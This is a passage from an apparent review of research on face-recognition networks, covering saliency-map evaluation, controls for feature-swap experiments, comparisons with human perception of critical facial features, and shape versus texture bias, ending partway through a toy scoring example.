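On each measure, FAME was best or tied for best in seven of the eight test conditions for this network. Its lead over CorrRISE, which covers random parts of the face with black squares, was often small. With the most distant cameras, FAME ranked fourth of the five methods on deletion.

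FAME avoids the hard edges of a patch when making a map. But the tests that evaluate the map still delete pixels, so unnatural images can still affect the ranking. FAME also finds the pixels where tiny changes most easily lower the score, but a real change to a nose or eyebrow would alter the image differently. The final blur has a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels, probably enough to merge an eyebrow with the eye below it.

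The choice of test can reverse a ranking of explanation methods. In *Faces in Focus*, Borsukiewicz and colleagues combined each person's saliency maps and masked the same positions in all of that person's photographs. Masks based on Grad-CAM++ reduced average accuracy on LFW to 62.2 percent, while those based on CorrRISE left it at 95.4 percent. CorrRISE makes a map for each pair of photographs, so a map that fits one pair may not fit the person's other photographs.

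### Controls for a sound experiment

An experiment on eyes could start by comparing these four versions of a photograph with a second photograph of the same person. The scores are invented.

| Version of the photograph | Cosine similarity | Score drop |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.70 | – |
| The person's own eyes, pasted from another photograph | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| A stranger's eyes | 0.50 | 0.20 |
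| A stranger's cheek, covering the same area | 0.63 | 0.07 |

The own-eyes version shows that pasting could account for 0.04 of the 0.20 drop. The remaining 0.16 is a reasonable estimate of the effect of having someone else's eyes, if a stranger's eyes blend in as well as the person's own. Ferrari and colleagues used this control and found that same-person swaps lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

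The cheek version shows whether a similar edit elsewhere lowers confidence as much. Here the stranger's eyes lowered confidence by 0.13 more than the stranger's cheek did. Random masks serve the same purpose in occlusion studies. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) applies the idea to whole images, first cropping them so that the face fills the same share of each, then covering equal areas of the face and the background with equally strong masks. It measures the face's importance by the difference between the two score drops.

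Masks of equal area can change the pixels by different amounts, so researchers should also report the size of the pixel change. A black rectangle over 800 pixels of cheek with an average brightness of 180 removes 144,000 units of brightness. Over an eyebrow region of the same size with an average of 60, it removes only 48,000. If the eyebrow mask still lowers the score more, the size of the pixel change can't be the reason. Strehle and colleagues included a pixel baseline of this kind in their study of face configuration. Dividing the score drop by the pixel change wouldn't be a valid correction, because a network's score doesn't change in proportion to brightness.

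The experiment also needs several networks, preferably with different training data. In one set of results from their 2025 study, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that masking the top 1 percent of pixels lowered the cosine by 0.093 to 0.177 across nine networks. The networks' ranking also changed with the size of the mask. The smallest ArcFace network lost more than the largest with 1 percent of the pixels masked (0.114 against 0.100), but less with 5 percent masked (0.223 against 0.296).

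Researchers should report both the score and the rank, or the match decision if they are testing pairs. In *Faces in Focus*, masks based on LayerCAM, the method behind the 2025 maps, reduced average accuracy only from about 96.7 to 95.8 percent, even though the earlier study had found clear drops in cosine similarity. *Faces in Focus* concluded that such drops alone are not enough evidence that a region is relevant. Accuracy alone can understate a feature's relevance, because the feature can contribute to every score without changing who ranks first.

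## Whether networks rely on the same features as people

People usually judge whether an edited portrait's lower score is reasonable by looking at the portrait themselves, and they find the drop puzzling if the face still looks like the same person. Their impression of the face is a good guide to a network's behaviour only if people and networks respond to the same features.

Some evidence suggests that networks rely on the same features as people. Zhang and colleagues point out that early studies of people ranked the eyes as the most important feature, followed by the mouth and nose, and that later studies suggested the eyebrows may matter even more than the eyes. Eyes and eyebrows also had the largest effects in most of the swap and masking tests on networks. But a person and a network could both need the eye region and still use different information from it. For example, one might use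 the colour of the iris and the other its position. A closer comparison therefore has to look at specific properties of each feature.

### Finding the features that people use

In *Reverse engineering the face space*, Abudarham and Yovel (2016) looked for the features that make a face look like a particular person. They listed 20 properties that people can name, including lip thickness, eye colour, nose size and the distance between the eyes. About 11 students rated each property on a scale from −5 to 5 in photographs of 100 men.

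The researchers reasoned that a property helps people tell faces apart only if they can reliably see how it differs between faces. They measured this reliability by how well the raters agreed. If everyone puts the same men at the thick-lipped end of the scale, the ratings correlate strongly. In a second test, another group of participants compared the properties in 50 pairs of faces. The typical correlation between two raters for lip thickness was 0.80 in the first test and 0.75 in the second, but for the distance between the eyes it was only 0.37 and 0.27.

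Agreement about a property doesn't prove that people use it to recognise faces, so Abudarham and Yovel edited 15 of the faces, copying features from other men in the collection. In some versions they replaced five high-agreement properties (hair colour, eyebrow thickness, eye shape, eye colour and lip thickness), and in others five low-agreement properties (mouth size, eye distance, face proportions, skin colour and nose size). New participants saw each edited face next to a different photograph of the original man and rated the pair from 1 (definitely the same person) to 6 (definitely different people).

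Even two unedited photographs of one man don't always get a rating of 1, so the researchers rescaled the results:

perceived difference = (edited pair − same-person pair) / (different-person pairs − same-person pair)

If two photographs of one man score 2, photographs of different men average 5, and the edited pair scores 3.5, the perceived difference is (3.5 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 0.5. A value near 0 means people still see the same man, and a value near 1 means they see someone else.

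| Properties replaced | Donor | Total change in the 20 ratings | Perceived difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with high agreement | Chosen to be as different as possible | 24.1 | 1.03 |
| Five with high agreement | Chosen at random | 16.3 | 0.92 |
| Five with low agreement | Chosen to be as different as possible | 20.8 | 0.47 |

Replacing the five high-agreement properties made people see a different man, so these are critical features. The size of the change can't explain the result. With random donors, replacing the critical features changed the ratings less than replacing the other five properties did, but people perceived a difference about twice as large.

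The non-critical features still had an effect. A value of 0.47 is almost halfway to a different person, and the participants' answers varied much more for these edits than for the others. Changing properties such as the size of a nose or the width of a mouth therefore affects how people judge a face, but it is usually not enough to make them see someone else.

Abudarham and Yovel also found that some features are probably critical because they look the same from several angles, which makes them more useful for recognising someone who has turned their head. They asked people to compare a face seen from the front with one turned to a three-quarter view. Agreement fell most for jaw width, chin shape, face proportions, and the shape and size of the nose. It fell much less for most of the critical features, including eye shape, eye colour and eyebrow thickness.

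All the photographs were of white men whom the participants didn't know, and none of the men had beards or glasses. The researchers warn that the list may differ for other groups. Hair colour, for instance, varies little among Asian or African faces, so it may not help people tell those faces apart.

### Showing the same edits to networks

In *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features* (2021), Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel gave edited faces of this kind to two Inception-v3 networks. They trained the first on 300 photographs of each of 1,000 people. The second had been trained to sort pictures into 1,000 object categories. On LFW, the face-trained network was right for 96.5 percent of pairs and the object-trained network for 69.8 percent.

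For each of 25 people, the team compared a reference photograph with four other images:

- a second photograph of the same person
- the second photograph with its non-critical features replaced
- the second photograph with its critical features replaced
- a photograph of someone else

The test measured the distance between the embeddings in each pair, with a larger distance corresponding to a lower similarity score. It shows how far an edit moves a face's embedding, and whether edits that move it far also make the face look very different to people. It has no threshold and no gallery, so it doesn't show whether the network would have identified anyone correctly.

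Changing critical features moved the face-trained network's embedding further than changing non-critical ones. In the object-trained network, the difference was much smaller. The team also compared both networks with people's ratings of the same images, measuring the mismatch with partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. The mismatch was 0.74 for the object-trained network and 0.17 for the face-trained one. The smaller mismatch was still statistically significant, so the face-trained network resembled people without matching them exactly.

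As a check, the researchers measured the distances between the raw pixels. These were about the same for critical changes, non-critical changes and different people, so the critical edits didn't simply alter more of the picture. The check is coarse because the reference was a separate photograph, and small differences between any two photographs may hide the effect of an edit.

The team then repeated the measurement at 17 layers of each network. In the early layers, the two networks gave similar results, and neither responded much more to critical features than to other features. They diverged only in the last three to five layers. Retraining only the last layer of the object-trained network on faces raised its accuracy on LFW to 83.3 percent, but its distances still differed clearly from those of the face-trained network. Retraining the last two layers raised accuracy to 95.7 percent, and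 the distances no longer differed significantly. Early layers trained on objects can therefore serve for faces as well, and the sensitivity to critical features comes from how the last layers process their output.

Abudarham and colleagues also tested each layer of the face-trained network on LFW, using that layer's output as the embedding. Layers that responded more strongly to critical than to non-critical features were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each layer builds on the one before it, and anything that increases steadily through the network would correlate strongly with accuracy.

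A second design, VGG-16, gave similar results. The team concludes that whatever information the networks use is correlated with the critical features, but does not claim that either network measures lip thickness or eye shape itself. A network could, for example, respond to the contrast around the mouth, which changes when someone replaces thin lips with thick ones.

Abudarham and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, people recognised none of the celebrities they were shown after four or five critical features had been changed. A sharp fall in a network's score after such an edit may therefore be correct, because people no longer regard the face as the same person. These experiments changed several critical features at once, so the same reasoning may not apply to changing only one, such as the eyebrows.

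### How much experience the sensitivity requires

Comparing a face-trained network with an object-trained one shows that training on faces matters, but not how much of this training a network needs. Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, therefore trained VGG-16 networks on 64 collections of photographs. The smallest had one photograph of each of two people, and the largest had 300 photographs of each of 1,000 people. For the smaller collections, they trained 30 networks on different sets of faces and averaged the results so that an unusual set would not distort them.

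A network needs training photographs of many people to learn how faces differ, and many photographs of each person to learn which differences to ignore. Accuracy on LFW never passed 75 percent when a network was trained on fewer than ten people, even with 300 photographs of each, or on fewer than five photographs per person, even with 1,000 people.

Networks that were more sensitive to critical features were also more accurate. In a linear fit across the 64 kinds of training, sensitivity to critical features accounted for 89 percent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 30 percent for sensitivity to non-critical features. The researchers also measured how well each network grouped photographs of the same person taken at different head angles. Sensitivity to critical features accounted for 86 percent of the variation in this ability, and sensitivity to non-critical features for 21 percent.

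The comparison with non-critical features makes this stronger evidence than the correlation across layers. If more training simply made a network more sensitive to every change in a face, both kinds of feature should have predicted accuracy about equally well. The results also fit the explanation that critical features are useful because they persist when the head turns, but they don't prove it, because the researchers varied the training and not the features.

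People may acquire the same sensitivity in another way. Rosemblaum and colleagues cite recordings from cameras worn by infants, which show that babies in their first year mostly see three people, from many angles. A network trained on so few people did poorly in this study. Adults know a few thousand faces, but they learn them over many years and also know things about the people, such as their names and relationships.

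Other similarities also depend on training with faces. Rosemblaum and colleagues cite studies in which face-trained networks, like people, had much more trouble with upside-down faces than with upside-down objects. Networks also tend to do worse on faces of a race that was missing from their training, much as people do with races they seldom see. Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, report that people and a network give similar weight to face shape.

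### Changing a face's apparent sex or race

One argument that networks and people rely on different features is that networks match some faces that people would call different. In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) tested six commercial systems, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. They numbered the systems in the results instead of naming them because they weren't trying to find the best one.

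The researchers started with photographs of 132 women and 170 men. To change a woman's apparent sex, a program calculated the difference in shape and colour between an average female face and an average male face, then added 120 percent of that difference to her photograph. They used the same method, with 100 percent of the difference, to make faces look Black. They then tested whether each system matched the altered face to another, unaltered photograph of the same person, taken with a different camera. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each system classified as a match.

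| System | Men made to look female | Women made to look male | Men made to look Black | Women made to look Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 93.5 | 88.6 | 19.4 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 98.5 | 55.8 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 91.7 | 31.1 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 42.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 31.8 | 18.3 |

Five of the six systems accepted nearly all the faces whose sex had been changed. Changing race had a much larger effect, though System 1 still accepted about three-quarters of the men.

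The transformations didn't always work as intended. Hancock and colleagues checked them using sex and race estimates from the software of Kairos, one of the six companies. After the sex transformation, the software classified all the women as male but only 129 of the 170 men as female, partly because some of the men had beards. The high match rates for men may therefore include some faces that still looked male, but this can't explain the rates for women. After the race transformation, the software classified nearly everyone as Black, but it also classified 105 of the 132 women as male, so those images may have changed in more than apparent race.

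Poor performance can't explain the matches either. On four difficult tests with ordinary photographs, people were right about 70 percent of the time, while System 1 made six errors in 700 trials. System 1 also accepted the most transformed faces overall. System 5, which accepted the fewest, often failed to match ordinary photographs of the same person. It used a strict threshold, so its low rates don't necessarily mean it was more sensitive to sex or race.

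Among the six systems, those that found more of the true matches in the ordinary tests also accepted more of the transformed faces. The correlation was 0.93 for the change of sex and 0.89 for the change of race. A lenient threshold would produce this pattern by itself, because it raises both numbers. But the correlations were still 0.78 for sex and 0.83 for race with a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the threshold. These figures are uncertain because there were only six systems, and the correlation of 0.78 was not statistically significant.

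Hancock and colleagues suggest that training may explain the pattern. A recognition network learns to ignore changes in lighting, angle, expression and age, and the networks that do this best may also ignore changes that seem decisive to people. The researchers don't consider the matches necessarily wrong, since the underlying face is the same.

The study tests whether networks and people make similar decisions, but the researchers report people's answers only for the ordinary photographs. They use other research on how strongly sex and race affect judgements of identity to infer that people would reject the transformed pairs. They also report the systems' match rates for those pairs without the similarity scores, so the change of sex may have lowered the scores substantially while leaving them high enough for a match.

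That would help to reconcile these results with the work on critical features, where edits to those features moved the embedding a long way. The two teams' editing methods may also explain part of the difference. Hancock's team added the same average difference to every face. If a woman's eyebrows are thicker than the average woman's, her transformed face has eyebrows thicker than the average man's by a similar amount, so it keeps what made her face distinctive. Abudarham and Yovel's strongest edits removed such distinctive differences by replacing thick eyebrows with thin ones. A network that mainly records how a face differs from the average would give the first face a high score and the second a low one. Neither team tested this idea.

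Hancock's team also found that people and the systems tended to have difficulty with the same pairs of photographs. For each pair in the ordinary tests, the team compared the systems' confidence scores with the share of people who answered correctly. The average correlation was 0.41 for photographs of the same person and 0.27 for photographs of different people. The same-person correlation is about what researchers would expect between people's results on two different face tests. The systems' scores correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.72 for same-person pairs and 0.57 for different-person pairs.

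### Two-tone and contrast-reversed faces

Hancock's systems accepted faces that people would probably reject, but people can also recognise some pictures that a network cannot. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, altered photographs of ten celebrities in four ways and tested both people and networks on naming the celebrities.

The mildest alteration was a slight blur. The second combined the blur with reversed contrast, as in a photographic negative, which disrupts the shading that helps people see the shape of a face. The third made every pixel either black or white, which produces what is known as a Mooney face. The fourth reversed the black and white. The researchers used two older network designs, AlexNet and VGG19, both trained on celebrity photographs.

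| Picture | People correct | Networks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Two-tone | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Blurred with reversed contrast | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Two-tone with reversed contrast | 53.1% | 18.0% |

People and networks identified blurred faces equally well, so the networks had clearly learned to recognize the celebrities. Reversing the contrast lowered people's accuracy by 27 percentage points and the networks' by 72. The eyebrows and lips keep their shape and position in a negative, but dark hairs on light skin become light hairs on dark skin. A network that has learned to respond to dark eyebrows may get little information from light ones, whereas people can apparently still use some of what they know about the face.

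This comparison tests how similar people and networks are in robustness, meaning how well recognition holds up on an unfamiliar kind of picture. The four kinds ranked in the same order of difficulty for people and networks, as did the pairs in Hancock's study, but the networks' accuracy fell far more. The gap may be a different size in current systems, which use newer designs and far more training data. Zhao and colleagues report only the percentage of correct names, so the networks' confidence in their correct answers is unclear.

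### Faces chosen to make the models disagree

All these comparisons share a weakness. Faces that differ in shape usually differ in colour and texture too, so two networks that work differently may still give similar results for most faces. If a network's results match people's judgements of such faces, the match could have several explanations. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* by designing faces for which the networks gave different results.

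They trained six networks with the same basic design, VGG-16, for different tasks:

- identifying people in real photographs
- identifying synthetic people in computer-generated images
- compressing and reconstructing real photographs
- compressing and reconstructing synthetic faces
- working out the shape, texture, pose and lighting that had produced a synthetic face, a task called inverse rendering
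- sorting photographs of objects into categories

The team then showed face pairs to 864 people. On each screen, a participant arranged six pairs from most alike to most different. Each network's order came from the distances between its representations of the two faces in each pair, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the participant's order and the network's. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, 0.94 if they differ only by a swap of two neighbouring pairs, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

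Half of the face pairs were random. For the other half, which the team called "controversial", a program gradually changed the faces until the networks ordered the pairs differently. It treated each network in turn as if it were the true model of human perception. It then checked how much better a second copy of that network predicted the order than the best of the other five did. If the difference between the two correlations is x, the program gave the set of faces a value of

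f(x) = −exp(−10x)

and tried to make the average value as high as possible. A lead of 0.1 for the right network gives −0.37, while a deficit of 0.1 gives −2.72. The program therefore worked hardest to avoid faces that would make the wrong network look best.

People don't agree perfectly with each other, so no network can predict everyone's answers. The researchers estimated how well a perfect model could do from how well the other participants' average order predicted each person's. They reported the gap between this level of human consistency and each network on a transformed scale:

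z = ½ × log[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

Here r is the correlation. Suppose the other participants predict a person's order with a correlation of 0.70, which is a z of 0.87. A network with a gap of 0.46 would then have a z of 0.41, or a correlation of 0.39. These figures are only illustrative, because the team averaged z over thousands of separate screens, and an average z doesn't convert exactly into an average correlation.

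The table compares the network that learned to identify people in real photographs with whichever of the six came closest to people. Smaller gaps are better.

| Faces shown | Choice of pairs | Gap for face identification | Smallest gap | Network with the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, from the front | Random | 0.147 | 0.140 | Reconstruction of photographs |
| Synthetic, from the front | Controversial | 0.292 | 0.246 | Inverse rendering |
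| Synthetic, at different angles | Random | 0.601 | 0.501 | Inverse rendering |
| Synthetic, at different angles | Controversial | 0.723 | 0.471 | Reconstruction of photographs |
| Photorealistic | Random | 0.420 | 0.420 | Face identification |
| Photorealistic | Controversial | 0.572 | 0.523 | Object categories |

In the first experiment, which used synthetic faces seen from the front, the random pairs couldn't distinguish the six networks from one another. With the controversial pairs, the face-identification network was among the top four, which did not differ significantly from each other.

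In the second experiment, the two synthetic faces in each pair appeared at angles 45 degrees apart. Training on face identification ranked last with random pairs and second to last with controversial ones. This is surprising because the work on critical features had linked face training with the ability to recognise a person from different angles. Guo and colleagues suggest that identification networks depend heavily on cues that change with the viewing angle.

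Unfamiliar pictures may be another reason. The network trained to identify synthetic people did much better with these faces, ranking a close second on random pairs and third on controversial ones. Its task was of the same kind, but its training images were similar to the test images. The synthetic heads also have no hair, one of the features that Abudarham and Yovel found to be critical for people.

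The third experiment used photorealistic faces, which are closest to the pictures that a recognition system normally handles. The network trained to identify faces beat all five other networks on random pairs. On controversial pairs, the network trained on objects had a small lead over it that was not statistically significant. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the face-identification network resembles people, because it did well even on faces designed to expose differences between the networks.

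When Guo and colleagues combined all the results, the object-category, face-identification and inverse-rendering networks tied for first place, with gaps from human consistency of 0.443, 0.456 and 0.462. The worst of the six networks had a gap of 0.591, only about 0.15 more than the best. Even the best network's gap was three times that difference, which means that all six were missing much of what people see in faces.

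The success of the object-trained network may be compatible with the finding that sensitivity to critical features needs training on faces, because the two studies used different tasks. Guo's participants ordered pairs by how different the faces looked, and most pairs showed two different people. Abudarham's team tested whether an edit made one person look like another. General visual features may be enough for the first task but not for the second.

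In *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks*, Jiahui and colleagues (2023) found that face-trained networks matched people's arrangements of faces, which mainly followed broad categories, but captured less well how people tell individuals apart. A network can therefore match people's judgments of which faces generally look alike while using different details to identify individuals.

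Guo's team used one network design and trained it for each task in only one way, so some differences may come from the choice of training images rather than the task. The team also compared people with whichever layer of each network fitted them best. For synthetic faces seen from the front, the best layers were in the middle of the network, while for photorealistic faces the two leading networks matched people best in their late layers. A middle layer may therefore order faces much as people do even when the similarity score, which comes from the end of the network, doesn't.

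## Whether networks read the layout of a face or its surface texture

Replacing someone's nose in an image changes its outline, how far it sticks out, its skin colour and its distance from the mouth. If the score falls, any of these changes could be the cause.

Research on object recognition gives a reason to suspect that face-recognition networks rely on surface texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested object-recognition networks on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), the networks had a texture bias of 57.1 to 82.8 percent, while people went almost entirely by shape. The result may not carry over to face-recognition networks, which must tell apart things that all have roughly the same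 shape.

### Spacing, form and colour

Configuration is the spacing of the facial features. Three-dimensional shape is the form of the whole surface, including how far the nose projects and how the jaw curves. Texture is the colour at each point on that surface.

Lipstick changes texture alone. A higher nose bridge changes shape but can leave the spacing of the features, or configuration, unchanged. Moving the mouth down changes the configuration and also the shape, because the chin gets shorter. Configuration is therefore only one part of shape, and a network could be very sensitive to it without responding much to the curve of a cheek.

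*Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* (Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2022) used the Basel face model. This is a morphable model, a program that generates faces from a mesh of points (the shape) and a map of colours painted onto it (the texture). It learned how faces vary by analysing three-dimensional scans of 200 adults. Because it stores the mesh and the colours separately, researchers can paint one person's colouring onto another person's shape.

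Eyebrows and the edges of the lips are mostly differences in colour, so they appear in the colour map and a morphable model treats them largely as texture. Research on objects often defines a texture more narrowly, as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which would include a patch of fur but not an eyebrow on a forehead.

In ordinary faces, shape and texture tend to vary together, so they are hard to separate. Jozwik and colleagues asked 26 people to arrange 232 pairs of generated faces by how different they looked, then tested how well various measures predicted these judgments. Distances based only on shape predicted them about as well as distances based only on texture or on both together.

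Jozwik and colleagues measured configuration by marking 30 key points on each face and using their positions, the distances between them and the ratios of those distances. All three predicted people's judgements poorly compared with the best measures, which included a network trained to identify faces. But everything about these faces varied at once, so the result shows only that spacing is a small part of what makes two faces look different. People might still notice a change in spacing when nothing else changes.

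### Moving features compared with replacing them

Strehle and colleagues tested networks with edits that changed either the spacing or the features. They started with frontal photographs of 144 women. They used 48 as targets and the other 96 as donors, two for each target. With Photoshop, they made eight versions of every target, or 384 altered images in all:

- the eyes closer together, and further apart
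- the mouth higher, and lower
- the eyes of one donor, and of the other
- the mouth of one donor, and of the other

For the spacing edits, the person editing moved the features until the face looked just noticeably different from the original, with no fixed limit in pixels. For the feature edits, the team blended the new eyes or mouth into the face to hide differences in skin tone and lighting.

Two face-recognition networks with very different designs, an Inception-ResNet and a deeper ResNet, then turned each image into an embedding of 512 numbers. The team compared 192 pairs of images, each pair showing opposite versions of the same face, such as one with the eyes moved in and one with the eyes moved out. They measured the difference between the two embeddings by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

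In both networks, the spacing edits moved the embeddings further apart than the feature edits did. Moving the mouth had more effect than moving the eyes, but replacing the mouth had about the same effect as replacing the eyes. The two networks ranked the pairs similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one design.

Strehle and colleagues measured the distance between embeddings. They used no gallery or match threshold, so their results can't show whether either network would still have recognised the women. Both images in each pair had been altered, so the distances also don't measure how much a score drops when an original photograph is altered.

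Comparing two opposite edits with each other may even exaggerate the effect of spacing. Suppose every edit turns the embedding 10 degrees away from the original, which lowers the cosine similarity by 0.015. Moving the eyes in and moving them out probably turn it in roughly opposite directions, so the two versions are about 20 degrees apart and their cosine distance is 0.060. There is no reason to expect mouths from two different donors to turn it in opposite directions. If those directions are at right angles, the distance between the two versions is 0.030. The spacing edit then appears twice as strong as the mouth edit, although both lower the score against the original photograph by the same amount.

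### The pixel comparison

The spacing edits might also have moved the embeddings further because they changed more of the picture. To check, Strehle and colleagues listed the red, green and blue values of every pixel in each image and calculated the cosine distance between the two lists for each pair of images.

The spacing edits had changed the pixels more, but the difference was modest, with an effect size (eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) of 0.105. In the embeddings, the effect size was 0.78 for one network and 0.81 for the other. These figures depend on both the size of the difference and its consistency across the 48 faces.

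The distance between embeddings was about the same as the distance between pixels for feature edits, but much larger for spacing edits. The team concludes that the networks amplify information about configuration and leave information about features unchanged. The amount of pixel change in a pair accounted for at most 9 percent of the variation in the distance between embeddings.

A cosine distance of 0.05 between two lists of pixels isn't equivalent to the same distance between two embeddings, so "left as it was" is hard to interpret for feature edits alone. The comparison between the two kinds of edit is more reliable, because the gap between them was much more pronounced in the embeddings than in the pixels.

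Strehle and colleagues suggest that the amplification comes from what the networks are trained to do. An object-recognition network has to label every chair as a chair, so it must ignore most differences in layout between chairs. A face-recognition network has to distinguish thousands of people whose features are all in nearly the same places, and small differences in spacing can help. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not include an object-trained network for comparison.

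A network can be sensitive to spacing without being able to identify someone from spacing alone. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, contrast-reversed faces kept their spacing, but the networks failed to identify most of them.

### Putting shape against texture

Strehle and Tong looked beyond spacing to overall shape. They used a morphable model to generate sets of three faces, each with a target and two alternatives that differed in shape or texture to various degrees. People chose the alternative that looked more like the target. The researchers also tested an Inception-ResNet-V1 network trained on faces, and treated the alternative whose final-layer responses correlated more strongly with those to the target as the network's choice.

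| View of the alternatives | People's choices that followed shape | Network's choices that followed shape |
|---|---|---|
| From the front, like the target | 70.1% | 60.4% |
| Turned by 22.5 degrees | 60.07% | 58.3% |

Both people and the network relied more on shape than on texture. The network's shape bias was weaker than people's when all the faces looked straight ahead, and nearly the same when the alternatives were turned. The shape biases of people and the network were correlated, at 0.51 for the front view and 0.46 for the turned one. But the network still relied on texture in about 40 percent of trials.

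Plesko, Goldmann and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Shape vs. Texture*. They swapped shape and texture between synthetic identities, then compared how four state-of-the-art face-recognition networks responded to faces with the right texture on the wrong shape and faces with the right shape under the wrong texture. The networks tended to favour texture. The team's summary gives no percentages, so this tendency could be slight or strong.

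Plesko and colleagues also covered parts of the faces to see which regions the responses depended on. Recognition by texture relied more on the area around the eyes, while recognition by shape drew on the face more evenly. If the colour map used for texture includes the eyebrows, swapping the texture replaces them too, and the region around the eyes had the largest effect on recognition in several of the masking and swapping tests. Some of the apparent preference for texture could therefore be a response to eyebrows and eyes rather than skin.

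### Whether the results conflict

The two findings need not contradict each other, because the teams asked different questions of different sets of networks. Strehle and Tong tested one network by asking which of two altered faces was closer to a target when the alterations varied in size. Plesko and colleagues tested four state-of-the-art networks by exchanging the shape or texture of whole identities.

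The size of the alterations can decide the result by itself. Morphable models usually measure change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much real faces vary. Suppose a network's similarity score falls by 0.03 for every standard deviation of change in shape and by 0.02 for every standard deviation of change in texture. If one alternative differs from the target only in shape and the other only in texture, which one scores higher depends on how far each was altered.

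| Change in shape | Change in texture | Score drop from shape | Score drop from texture | Closer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | The one with the target's shape |
| 2 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.08 | The one with the target's texture |

The same network is more sensitive to shape than to texture in both rows, but an experiment made up of trials like the one in the second row would still show a texture bias.

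Plesko and colleagues swap whole identities, so the shapes and textures differ by as much as those of two generated people, and the size of the change isn't arbitrary. This brings their design closer to the practical question of what distinguishes one person from another. The results still depend on the generator, because too little variety in its skin would make texture look less useful than it is, and overly smooth shapes would do the same to shape. The Basel model was built from 200 people who were mostly white and relatively young, so it probably understates how much skin varies in the wider population.

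The choice of faces has changed results in this field before. Guo and colleagues compared how well different networks predicted human judgements of faces. The network trained to identify synthetic people was one of the two worst on the controversial frontal faces, but it did much better when the team turned the heads.

The 2024 study of spacing doesn't settle the question either. Its feature edits replaced both the colours and the local shape of the eyes or mouth, so they didn't isolate texture, and its spacing edits left most of the face's shape unchanged. Both networks in the study responded strongly to a displaced mouth, but a network could do that and still depend more on colour than on shape to tell two whole faces apart.

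### What a conflict between cues can measure

The shape and texture swaps are a version of the cue-conflict test, the method behind the cat with the elephant's skin. Researchers usually summarise such a test with one number. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the formula:

shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

Shape bias counts only answers that match a picture's shape or texture, so it does not measure how often a network recognises either one. A network that names the shape in 45 of 100 pictures and the texture in 45 has a shape bias of 50 percent, and so does a network that names each in only 5 and gets the other 90 wrong.

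The pictures have problems too. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows examples in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines of the object it came from. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make the same criticism of the original 2018 pictures. They add that the texture filled the background as well as the object, so the networks received much more texture than shape. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

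Morphable faces avoid some of this because the colours stay on the face and the program stores them separately from the mesh. But the colour map still includes the outline of an eyebrow, so swapping textures also swaps some local shape.

A nose casts a shadow and catches the light because of its shape, but in a photograph this shading is a pattern of light and dark, much like a texture. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, measured how much shading matters for objects. They made pictures of 100 computer models of objects such as elephants and mugs from 12 angles, covering each model with the surfaces of other objects. In one set of pictures they kept the shading and shadows, and in the other they reduced each object to a flat, filled outline.

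Five object-recognition networks classified 35 percent of flat-outline pictures by shape and 27 percent by texture, a shape bias of 56 percent. With shading, their shape bias rose to 70 percent. Earlier tests that removed the shading may have made networks look more dependent on texture than they are.

Shading helped people and networks differently. People gained nothing from it when an object faced them or stood in profile, but their accuracy rose from 85 to 94 percent when the object faced away. The networks gained more in the ordinary views (12 points) than in the awkward ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern. If the same holds for faces, a network that appears to follow shape in a rendered portrait could be matching the shadow beside the nose without representing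 how far the nose sticks out.

### Why the winning cue may not be the one that matters

Even a perfect cue-conflict test would not show how a network recognises an ordinary photograph, in which shape and texture belong to the same person. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a network's "cue preference", which is the cue it follows when shape and texture conflict, from its "feature reliance", which is how much successful recognition depends on each cue when the two agree.

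A small example shows how a network's confidence can fall while its identification stays correct. The network compares a photograph of Anna with stored images of Anna, Ben and Carla. It adds up to 4 points for a matching shape and up to 5 for a matching texture. Carla has the same colouring as Anna but a different shape, so she gets 1 point for shape. Ben gets 1 point for shape and none for texture.

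| Picture | Anna | Carla | Ben | Top-ranked identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, unaltered | 9 | 6 | 1 | Anna |
| Anna's shape with Ben's texture | 4 | 1 | 6 | Ben |
| Anna without texture | 4 | 1 | 1 | Anna |
| Anna without shape | 5 | 5 | 0 | Tie between Anna and Carla |

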